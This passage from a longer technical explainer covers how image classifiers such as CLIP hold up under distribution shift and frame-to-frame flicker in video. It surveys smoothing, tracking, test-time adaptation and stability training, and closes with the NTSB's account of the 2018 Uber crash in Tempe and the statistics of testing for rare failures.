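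Among the more accurate networks, those above the line had mostly trained on far more data, but they were only slightly above it. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures was 0.2 points below. The most promising result on flicker came from EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained partly on labels that another network gave to 300 million pictures. Its worst-frame accuracy was 2.4 points above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points above on YTBB-Robust.

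Adding more photographs of the same sort seems to move a network along the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy, without lifting it above that line. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the line. Removing up to seven eighths of the classes had the same result. The experiment only covered training sets up to the size of ImageNet, so much larger sets could behave differently.

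### Captions in place of a fixed list

A much larger rise came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). To cover many subjects, the researchers searched the web for pictures whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pictures for each.

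CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, without a fixed list of classes. It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. Each training step uses 32,768 pictures with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers resemble those of its own caption more than those of the other 32,767. The same step also compares each caption with all the pictures.

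To use CLIP as a classifier, one types the class names, usually in a phrase such as "a photo of a cab". Let $u$ be the vector for the picture and $v_k$ the vector for the $k$-th phrase, both scaled to length 1. The share for class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{c\,u \cdot v_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{c\,u \cdot v_j}}$$

where $c$ is a number learned in training, at most 100. This is the same softmax as before, except that the text network now supplies the vector that an ordinary classifier stores as the weights $w_k$ of its last layer. With $c = 100$ and similarities of 0.28 for "cab", 0.25 for "traffic light" and 0.22 for "street sign", the confidence in "cab" is 0.95. Researchers call this use of typed names zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes in the test.

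The table compares the best CLIP network with two of the strongest earlier ones. FixResNeXt-101 was trained on a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet. The "adapted" version of CLIP has a new last layer trained on ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid, anchor → worst frame | YouTube, anchor → worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 88.0% → 82.1% | 67.7% → 63.5% |
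| FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4% | 78.0% | 57.8% | 85.8% → 72.2% | 68.9% → 57.7% |
| CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | 66.2% | 89.1% → 77.2% | 68.7% → 63.1% |
| CLIP, typed names | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 95.3% → 89.2% | 95.2% → 88.5% |

When CLIP is given only the class names as text, it is no more accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-101, but it loses far less accuracy on shifted pictures. The line for ImageNetV2 predicts an accuracy of 64.4%, and CLIP scores 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.7 points. Across the seven natural shifts that Radford and colleagues used, CLIP networks closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted pictures.

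### Where the gain on video comes from

The jump on the YouTube frames, from under 70% to 95.2%, is too large to come from better vision alone. For the YouTube category "person", an ImageNet network has only narrower classes such as "groom", whereas CLIP can use the word "person" itself.

Radford and colleagues also ran CLIP with ImageNet's class names and converted its answers to the video categories, as an ordinary network requires. On both video collections, this version did about as well as the one adapted to ImageNet. Most of the remaining gain must therefore come from giving CLIP the names of the video categories directly. Averaged over anchor and worst-frame accuracy, that gain is about 26 points on YouTube and 9 on ImageNet-Vid. Radford and colleagues attribute CLIP's large improvement on the video sets to this ability to work with any class names. Much of its apparent robustness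 to video thus comes from removing the mismatch between ImageNet's labels and the video labels.

The figures for flicker support this reading. CLIP with typed class names and EfficientNet-L2, the best ImageNet network, with its ImageNet labels both lose about 6% to 7% of their anchor accuracy between the anchor frame and the worst neighbouring frame, on both collections. CLIP classifies many more frames correctly, but its correct answers are about as likely as EfficientNet-L2's to fail on a neighbouring frame.

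The choice of labels can also affect flicker. CLIP adapted to ImageNet loses 13% of its anchor accuracy on ImageNet-Vid, twice as much as when it uses 30 broad class names typed in as text, although the image network is the same. One possible reason is that ImageNet's thousand narrow classes produce more close calls, such as between a breed of dog and a kind of fox.

### The gain after training on ImageNet

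Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points, roughly what the field had taken three years to achieve. The gain partly carried over to ImageNetV2, where accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 4.7 on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. On the video frames, accuracy hardly changed when both versions of the model used the same ImageNet class names.

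Adaptation raised the network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 but reduced its effective robustness there from 5.7 points to about 1.3, leaving it closer to the line. The loss is gradual. With 16 labelled pictures per class, the adapted CLIP was as accurate on ImageNet as CLIP using typed class names, but it was already less robust on the other sets.

Radford and colleagues changed only the last layer and left open whether fine-tuning the whole network would do the same. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a milder result for OpenCLIP networks. Fine-tuning on ImageNet made them less robust, but they remained clearly more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet. So if a network trained on captioned images is fine-tuned for a street camera, it probably keeps part of its advantage, but it would need to be tested on footage from other cameras to know how much. Fine-tuning on video frames did raise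 accuracy on frames of the same kind, but there the new training data resembled the test data.

### Why does CLIP cope better?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of language in training, the use of typed names in testing, and the training objective.

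Their main experiment trained two ResNet-50s on the same photographs, 463,622 ImageNet training images for which they had recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. They trained the first on this text using CLIP's method and the second on class labels. Both models fell roughly on the line, whereas the first should have been above it if language made networks robust.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of web pictures but removing most of the language. They first trained a network on 15 million pictures without any text. They then gave an ImageNet label to each picture whose caption contained a class name, and fine-tuned the network on those pictures. It became about as accurate as a network trained in CLIP's way. Large gains in effective robustness appeared only when the training pictures changed, so they conclude that the diversity of the pictures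 is the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers use pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

The first experiment's weakness is that its best captioned network, trained on less than half of ImageNet, classified only 31.5% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. Language might help a stronger network more. But the second experiment supports the same conclusion, and so does *Interpreting CLIP*, where networks trained on the same captions typically lost more than half their accuracy under shift.

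Training on hundreds of millions of web pictures may help because the collection contains near copies of the test pictures, rather than because it is diverse. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found some evidence for this in LAION-400M, the public collection used to train several open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04% of them. CLIP classified 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar training picture.

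To find out how much this matters, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the advantage and trained CLIP again. For every test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and deleted all web pictures that were more similar still. What remained was no closer to the test than ImageNet is. They started from about 200 million web pictures plus ImageNet itself:

| Training pictures | Number removed | ImageNet | Sketches | ObjectNet |
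|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Without close matches to the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Removing the close matches lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by about 5 or 6 points. An ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy would get only about 14% of the sketches right, so CLIP's lead shrank from about 36 points to about 30. The deletions made no noticeable difference on ObjectNet, whose photographs are more like video frames than sketches are. Even before the deletions, the web collection wasn't much closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet was.

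The method measures similarity with a CLIP network, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP sometimes gives low similarity to two copies of a picture with fur or stripes if different programs resized them. The method may therefore have missed some copies, though it would take a great many to produce a 30-point lead. A more serious limit is that deleting close matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other animals, so the network still learns what sketches look like.

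The two studies are therefore compatible. The training pictures explain most of CLIP's robustness, and near copies of the test images account for only a small part of that effect. It is still unclear which aspect of the pictures' variety makes the model robust. Neither study tests video frames, so extending this explanation to video is an assumption.

### Blur, compression and unfamiliar inputs

Training on more varied images helps less when the test images are artificially degraded. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) compares the share of ImageNet accuracy that networks keep under natural shifts and under artificial changes such as blur, noise and JPEG compression. A large CLIP network kept 93.8% under natural shifts but only 67.6% under artificial changes, while EfficientNet-L2 kept 80.7% and 81.9% respectively. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation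 Models* (2024) likewise finds that CLIP improves on standard networks under natural shifts, including the two video sets, but generally not on the rest of the benchmark.

This matters for video because real footage combines both kinds of change. A new street is a natural shift, while motion blur and compression artefacts are more like the artificial ones. The two video sets contain some of each, but their human reviewers removed neighbouring frames whose blur differed clearly from the anchor frame's. Worst-frame accuracy may therefore understate the effect of a sudden camera shake.

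CLIP can also fail on simple pictures that its training data don't cover. It got 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits right, fewer than a basic statistical method applied directly to the pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the 400 million training pictures and found almost none that resembled the digits. CLIP also read only 51% of house numbers in photographs correctly, which they blame partly on blur and low resolution. They say CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalization, although the problem arises less often because fewer inputs are new to CLIP.

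### What an open vocabulary changes

Typed names most clearly remove the errors caused by missing labels. A user who knows that a camera will record pavements and pedestrians can type both words, and the network no longer has to choose between "jean" and "umbrella". Names can also be as broad as the task requires, so "dog" is enough if the task is only to detect whether there is a dog.

But users of an open-vocabulary model can fill a gap in its list of labels only if they know which names are missing. CLIP's softmax assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across the phrases it is given, so an object that nobody listed gets the label of something else, possibly with high confidence. In the 2026 study of ImageNet's mislabelled pictures, vision-language models rejected unlisted objects far more reliably when given the objects' correct names than when given names that a language model had guessed.

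Free choice of names also introduces an error that ImageNet's list largely avoids, since no ImageNet class contains another. Suppose the user in the example above adds "taxi" to the list, and its similarity to the picture is 0.278, just below the 0.280 for "cab". The shares become

$$p(\text{cab}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2} + e^{-3} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.53 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(\text{taxi}) \approx 0.44$$

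Confidence in "cab" has dropped from 0.95 to 0.53, although the picture and the network are the same. A threshold of 0.6 would now hide both labels, and a tiny change in the next frame could change which one ranks first. Adding the confidence scores of labels that mean the same thing solves this, but someone has to notice the overlap first.

CLIP's accuracy also depends on the exact wording of the class descriptions. Putting "a photo of" before each description improved its results at matching pictures with captions by one to two points, and using ObjectNet's own class names instead of ImageNet's raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Some words are ambiguous, so CLIP may apply "crane" to both birds and building sites. CLIP has also learned to read printed text to some extent, so the word "bakery" on the side of a van could cause it to choose a label other than "van".

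### Newer models, and a test from the air

CLIP's worst-frame scores date from 2021, and a current model may do considerably better. More recent evidence comes mostly from other tasks. The 2025 study in which small sideways shifts changed GPT-4o's answers and the 2026 study of unlisted objects both used still pictures. Neither measures how often a model mislabels a frame of ordinary video from a hand-held or body-worn camera. Comparing a 2026 model with CLIP would require running it on the same frame sets, with the same names and the same rule for a correct answer.

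In *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (August 2026), Jamwal tested SegEarth-OV on footage of five outdoor scenes filmed from a moving drone. SegEarth-OV is an open-vocabulary model for aerial pictures that does segmentation, meaning it labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. Jamwal gave it eight class names, such as building, road and tree, and measured flicker as the share of pixels whose label changed from one sampled frame to the next.

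On average, 30.25% of the pixels changed their label. Some of these changes are correct, because a pixel that showed a roof in one frame may show the road in the next when the drone moves. Jamwal therefore used the recorded depth and camera position to match each point with its place in the following frame. After this correction, 26.24% of the matched points still changed their label, so camera motion accounts for only about an eighth of the flicker.

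These figures can't be compared with worst-frame accuracy, because a segmentation model can get a band of pixels wrong around every tree while a classifier labels the whole frame correctly. Each scene had only 20 frames, spread over the drone's path, so the view may have changed much more from one to the next than it does between video frames a thirtieth of a second apart. Errors in the recorded depth could also have caused the wrong points to be matched, making the labels seem less stable. And since only one frame per sequence had ground-truth labels, the study measures whether the model's labels agree with one another, not whether they are correct.

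It is also unclear whether the open vocabulary increased or reduced flicker. On the one scene where Jamwal compared models without correcting for motion, SegEarth-OV changed 15.7% of its labels and SegFormer, an ordinary segmentation model, changed 25.4%. A second comparison tracked fixed spots on the ground and on buildings across all five scenes, using three categories the models share. At spots seen in at least three frames, an average of 87% of SegEarth-OV's labels matched the spot's most common label, against 94% for SegFormer. SegFormer was more consistent here, but the comparison somewhat favored it, because about a third of SegFormer's labels were dropped for falling outside the three categories and hardly any of SegEarth-OV's were.

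## What do errors on single frames cost when a system runs for hours?

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a classifier that gets 99% of them right still makes 1,080 errors an hour. How much harm these errors cause depends on how long each one lasts and what the rest of the system does with the label.

### From error rates to episodes

If the 1,080 wrong frames come in runs of 30, they form 36 episodes of one second each. If the errors are independent, they form about 1,070 episodes, nearly all of them a single frame long. With a frame rate of $r$ per second, an error rate of $e$ and an average run of $L$ wrong frames, the number of episodes per hour is

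$$N = \frac{3600\,r\,e}{L}$$

We can calculate $e$ from average accuracy, but not $L$. Most viewers would hardly notice a wrong label that lasts a thirtieth of a second, but could easily read one that lasts a second. A car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres in that second.

The two cases differ most in how often long errors occur. If errors are independent, a run of five or more wrong frames would occur about once in ten years of continuous running, since the probability that five given frames are all wrong is $0.01^5$. If errors come in runs of 30 frames, such a run occurs 36 times an hour. Real classifiers are closer to the second case, because their errors cluster in short stretches of video, as the tests of worst-frame accuracy showed.

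Clustering also makes the error rate harder to measure. If episodes start at random and average 36 an hour, one hour will usually contain between 24 and 48, so an estimate from an hour of labelled footage could easily be off by a third. With 1,080 independent errors an hour, the estimate would usually be within about 6% of the true rate.

### What a vote over several frames can fix

The simplest remedy is to let neighbouring frames vote. Suppose there are only two possible labels and each frame has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority vote over five frames is wrong only if at least three of them are:

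$$\binom{5}{3}\,0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + \binom{5}{4}\,0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.009$$

A majority vote over five frames cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.9% if errors on different frames are independent. But if the classifier always gets all five frames right or all five wrong, the error rate stays at 10%.

Voting also delays the response to a real change. When a cab drives into view, "cab" doesn't win a vote over the last five frames until its third frame, two frames late. In general, a vote over the last $2m+1$ frames removes an isolated run of up to $m$ wrong frames and delays a real change by $m$ frames. Removing the one-second errors above would require a vote over 61 frames, which would delay real changes by one second. It would also hide any object that is in view for a second or less, because the vote treats a brief appearance the same way as a brief error. Programs that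 process recorded video can avoid the delay by including later frames in the vote, but they would still miss brief appearances.

Averaging the softmax outputs instead of voting gives more weight to confident frames. If "cab" scores 0.55 on four frames and 0.01 on the fifth, its average is 0.44, so it loses even though it ranked first on four of the five frames.

Smoothing therefore removes flicker, including much of the flicker that aliasing causes, but leaves persistent errors in place. If the network labels a goose "warplane" in every frame, the smoothed label is still "warplane". The same happens with pavement, for which the network has no class, if it gets the same wrong label throughout.

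Smoothing has made little difference to accuracy on real driving footage. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) averaged a segmentation network's predictions over a sliding window on KITTI-STEP, a set of urban driving videos. They measured accuracy by mean IoU, which averages a score over the classes. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labels assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Smoothing raised mean IoU only from 53.8% to 54.2%, even though they chose the window length that worked best on those same videos.

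One explanation is that most of the wrong pixels were also wrong in the neighbouring frames. Averaging may also have blurred the edges of moving objects, offsetting some of the gain. Mean IoU doesn't measure flicker, so the labels may still have looked steadier.

### Linking detections across frames

When several objects move through the picture, a program first has to work out which boxes in neighbouring frames show the same object. Han, Khorrami and colleagues (2016), in *Seq-NMS for Video Object Detection*, describe a method that does this after an ordinary detector has processed every frame. It links two boxes in neighbouring frames if they overlap by more than half of the area they cover together. It then finds the chain of linked boxes with the highest total score, gives every box in the chain the chain's average score, and deletes other boxes that overlap with those in the chain. It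 repeats this until no chains are left.

Suppose a detector gives a dog's boxes scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 in four frames, the third of which is blurred. If each score is replaced with the average, 0.7, the detector still detects the dog in the blurred frame. On the ImageNet video validation set, this averaging raised mean average precision from 44.9% to 51.4%. Seven of the 30 categories gained more than 10 points, but average precision fell for trains and whales.

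The same step can also spread errors. Adding any box with a positive score increases the chain's total, so a chain may continue after its object has gone. If the dog scores 0.9 in three frames and then leaves, and a bush in the same place scores 0.1 for "dog", the bush can join the chain and have its score raised to 0.7. Han and colleagues found clips where false detections accumulated this way, and others where a chain drifted from one object to a similar one nearby.

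Seq-NMS came third in the 2015 ImageNet video competition. The winner, T-CNN, also rescored chains of boxes (tubelets) and reached 73.8% on the validation set. Its single-frame detector scored 67.7%, and combining information across frames added 6.7 points, compared with up to 7.3 for Seq-NMS. Most of T-CNN's lead therefore came from better detection on single frames.

Later detectors combine information from many frames inside the network, so a separate linking step has less to do. *Sequence Level Semantics Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (2019) describes a detector that uses the whole sequence. Adding Seq-NMS lowered its score by 0.21 points for one version and 0.57 for another.

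### Flicker as a sign of error

Flicker can also show which frames a network needs to learn from. In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018) looked for confident detections that matched nothing in the neighbouring frames. They reasoned that a detector may briefly mistake a hand for a face, but stop doing so when the hand moves slightly.

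They checked samples of these isolated detections by hand. Of 511 supposed faces, 453 were errors, 16 were real faces and 42 were ambiguous. Of 328 supposed pedestrians, 244 were errors and 21 were ambiguous, which leaves 63 real ones, or about one in five. A driving system that ignored isolated detections would therefore sometimes ignore real people.

Jin and colleagues instead used the flicker for training. They ran a pedestrian detector on 40 YouTube videos of driving and walking, averaging about half an hour each. They collected 14,967 frames with isolated detections, as well as frames where the detector missed a person it was otherwise detecting steadily. They then trained the detector further on both kinds of frame and its original labelled pictures. The measure below is the log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over different tolerances for false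 alarms.

| Further training | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| Longer training on the original pictures | 22.4% |
| With isolated detections as errors to avoid | 18.8% |
| With vanished pedestrians as objects to find | 19.4% |
| With both | 18.7% |

Longer training explains only a small part of the gain. The method needed no new human labels, whereas a person looking for false detections might have to check about a thousand images to find one. But the method can find only errors that appear in some frames and not in others. If a detector labels the same post as a pedestrian throughout a clip, the method will treat the post as a real pedestrian.

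Explicit rules can detect more kinds of error. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs that flag implausible outputs. One flags a car that disappears and reappears within a second, and another flags three vehicles that occupy nearly the same space. A third compares the classes given to an object across frames and proposes the most common one as a correction.

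They tested three such checks on video of a street at night. Of 50 cases flagged by each check, 88% to 100% contained a real detector error. Some of these errors had confidences around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a confidence threshold would not have caught them. The figures don't show how many errors the checks missed, and a check for changes will miss a label that is wrong in every frame.

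Kang and colleagues also used the corrections as training labels. After training on 750 frames that the flicker check had flagged and 250 random ones, the detector's mean average precision rose from 34.4% to 49.9%. The training and test footage came from the same street on different days, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

### Adapting the network during the video

Unlike these methods, which all leave the network's weights fixed while it runs, test-time training keeps adjusting them on the video itself. New frames have no labels, so Wang and colleagues gave the network a second task that needs none, filling in hidden parts of the picture. For each new frame, the program hides 80% of the picture, compares the network's reconstruction with the real pixels, and adjusts the weights shared by the two tasks before segmenting the frame. The next frame starts from the adjusted weights.

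The training also uses recent frames, up to 1.6 seconds back. A longer window gives a less noisy training signal, but its older frames may show a different place. The paper gives an upper bound on the extra error:

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(k^2\beta^2\eta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of frames in the window, $\eta$ limits how much neighbouring frames differ, and $\sigma^2$ measures how poorly the fill-in task stands in for the real one. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the network's loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best window:

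$$k = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2\eta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If neighbouring frames differ eight times as much, the best window is a quarter as long.

The researchers tested the method on KITTI-STEP and on COCO Videos, a set of three five-minute videos that resemble what a person sees while walking around. The network, Mask2Former, had been trained on photographs. It scored 44.9 for outlining individual objects in photographs but only 16.7 on COCO Videos.

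| Adaptation | COCO Videos, objects (average precision) | KITTI-STEP test videos (mean IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.5% |
| To each frame separately | 35.4 | 52.5% |
| To the whole video at once | 33.6 | 51.2% |
| To recent frames, carrying the weights forward | 37.6 | 54.3% |

On COCO Videos, most of the gain from test-time training comes from adapting to each frame without using information from earlier frames. This suggests that the method helps with persistent errors caused by distribution shift, which smoothing can't fix. Adapting to the whole video worked less well than adapting to recent frames, even though it used more data. The order of the frames also matters, since the method did worse on KITTI-STEP than the network without adaptation when the frames were shuffled.

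The method is slow. It took 4.1 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 1.8 without adaptation, so an hour of video at ten frames a second would take about 41 hours. Modi, Noel and colleagues (2026), in *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, reduce the work by training only when a frame contains something new. They measure its novelty as

$$S = \log(1+v)\,(1-A)$$

where $v$ is the difference between the new frame and the network's prediction of it, and $A$ is the similarity between the network's internal values for the current frame and for the last one it trained on. A shaking camera changes many pixels, so $v$ is high, but $A$ stays near 1 and $S$ stays low. A cut from a street to a room raises $S$ sharply. The program adapts when $S$ is more than one standard deviation above its recent average.

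This version scored 45.1 on COCO Videos and 59.5% on the KITTI-STEP test videos, at 0.7 seconds per frame. Some of the speed-up may come from a different implementation, because 0.7 seconds is less than the time listed for the network without adaptation. The method could keep up with a live camera recording one frame per second, but it would be about 21 times too slow at 30 frames per second. Modi and colleagues also collected videos of city walking tours up to three hours long, because earlier test videos lasted only a few minutes.

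One risk of adapting without labels is that a network can get better at filling in missing pixels but not at identifying what is in the frame, and a bad adjustment carries over to later frames. The scores above are averages, so they don't show whether the remaining errors last longer.

### Training for stable predictions

It is cheaper at run time to make the network stable beforehand. One way is to add a penalty for changes between neighbouring frames, such as

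$$\sum_t \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert^2$$

where $p_t$ is the list of softmax shares for frame $t$. This penalty is zero for a network that always gives the same answer, right or wrong, so training also has to reward correct labels.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Time2General*, penalise changes in the network's predictions only where the correct label stays the same, so the network can still respond when a car moves and reveals the road. They also vary the time between training frames, because cameras have different frame rates. They trained it on ordinary driving video and tested it on street scenes with artificial bad weather. The table compares it with the best of five earlier methods on each measure. The consistency score measures how stable predictions are over eight frames.

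| Condition | Mean IoU, new method | Mean IoU, best earlier | Consistency, new method | Consistency, best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 49.3% | 46.8% | 80.4% | 75.0% |
| Frost | 32.3% | 30.4% | 41.3% | 37.9% |
| Snow | 44.6% | 41.0% | 83.3% | 79.1% |
| Spatter | 48.6% | 43.0% | 85.1% | 80.6% |

The new method was more accurate and more stable in all four conditions, although it was only about half as consistent in frost as in the others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the network also combines information from several frames. But using several frames doesn't guarantee success, since the two earlier methods designed for video were much less accurate here than the three designed for single pictures in unfamiliar conditions.

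Stability training can be done without video. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time in Static Classifiers*, make artificial clips by gradually rotating, zooming or brightening a photograph. They keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a small classifier on top of it. Training rewards the correct class, penalises sudden changes, and compares each sequence of softmax outputs with a typical sequence for its class. They report better results at telling similar classes apart and at detecting unusual events in video. Neither task measures how long a classifier mislabels an ordinary object on a street.

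### Where a rare error is cheap

Someone who searches their photos for "dog" and finds a sheep among the results loses perhaps a second. Even a gross error does little harm here, because a person looks at the result before acting on it. Leaving a photo out of the results can do more harm, since the user may never find out that it exists.

Individual errors also matter little in large statistical studies, as long as they don't all skew the results in the same direction. Kang and colleagues describe a research lab that studied bias in over ten years of television news by detecting faces every three seconds and classifying their gender. A few random errors would hardly change the totals, but if the program always misclassified a presenter who appears every evening, the errors would add up over thousands of broadcasts.

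A car that brakes by itself has no such margin. Suppose its detector produces 36 false episodes an hour, one in a thousand of them looks like an obstacle directly ahead, and a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours. There would be 36 false emergencies for every real one. Braking hard each time would be dangerous, so designers have a reason to make the system wait for confirmation. But in a real emergency, the wait uses up time needed for braking.

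### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

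The system combined data from eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
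| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The crash shows how a changing label can disable a later stage of a system, though it is not evidence about image classifiers, because the first classification came from radar and the rest from lidar. A program needs at least two positions to estimate an object's speed. Whenever the classification changed, this system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object that wasn't moving.

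A steadier label wouldn't have been enough. When the system kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane, as traffic does. A vote over recent frames would still have produced a wrong label, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the system's design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

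The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because its designers worried about false alarms, it then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. After that second, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, but the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

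The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also blamed ATG's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and oversight of its operators. The other factors it cited were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

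ATG had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and ATG's could interfere with each other. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. The built-in braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, assuming its sensors worked perfectly.

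### Testing for errors that rarely happen

A long driving record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the time of the crash, ATG's vehicles had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times. ATG's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, but none involved hitting a pedestrian.

If an event doesn't occur in $n$ independent trials, the highest probability $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

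$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Driving 50,000 laps without hitting anyone is still consistent with a rate as high as one collision per 17,000 laps, or about 190,000 miles. Even this bound is too favourable to the system, because the software changed over time and operators could take over before a collision. Operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, even if a fatal outcome was rare.

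Counting only collisions ignores much of the evidence. Engineers could also search the recorded data for objects whose class keeps changing, even when no collision occurred. Comparing sensors can also reveal persistent errors. Kang and colleagues tested a check that flags disagreements between a lidar detector and a camera detector, and 49 of the 50 flagged cases they examined contained a real error. The check can't find an object that both detectors miss.

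Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare event with new software. ATG changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then reran the Tempe scenario with a September 2018 version of the software. In the simulation, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the crash. The company ran this test itself on a failure it already knew about, so the result provides little evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

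A fix for missed hazards also needs a test for false alarms. ATG removed the one-second suppression of braking and reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas its vehicles had driven at up to 45 mph before the crash.
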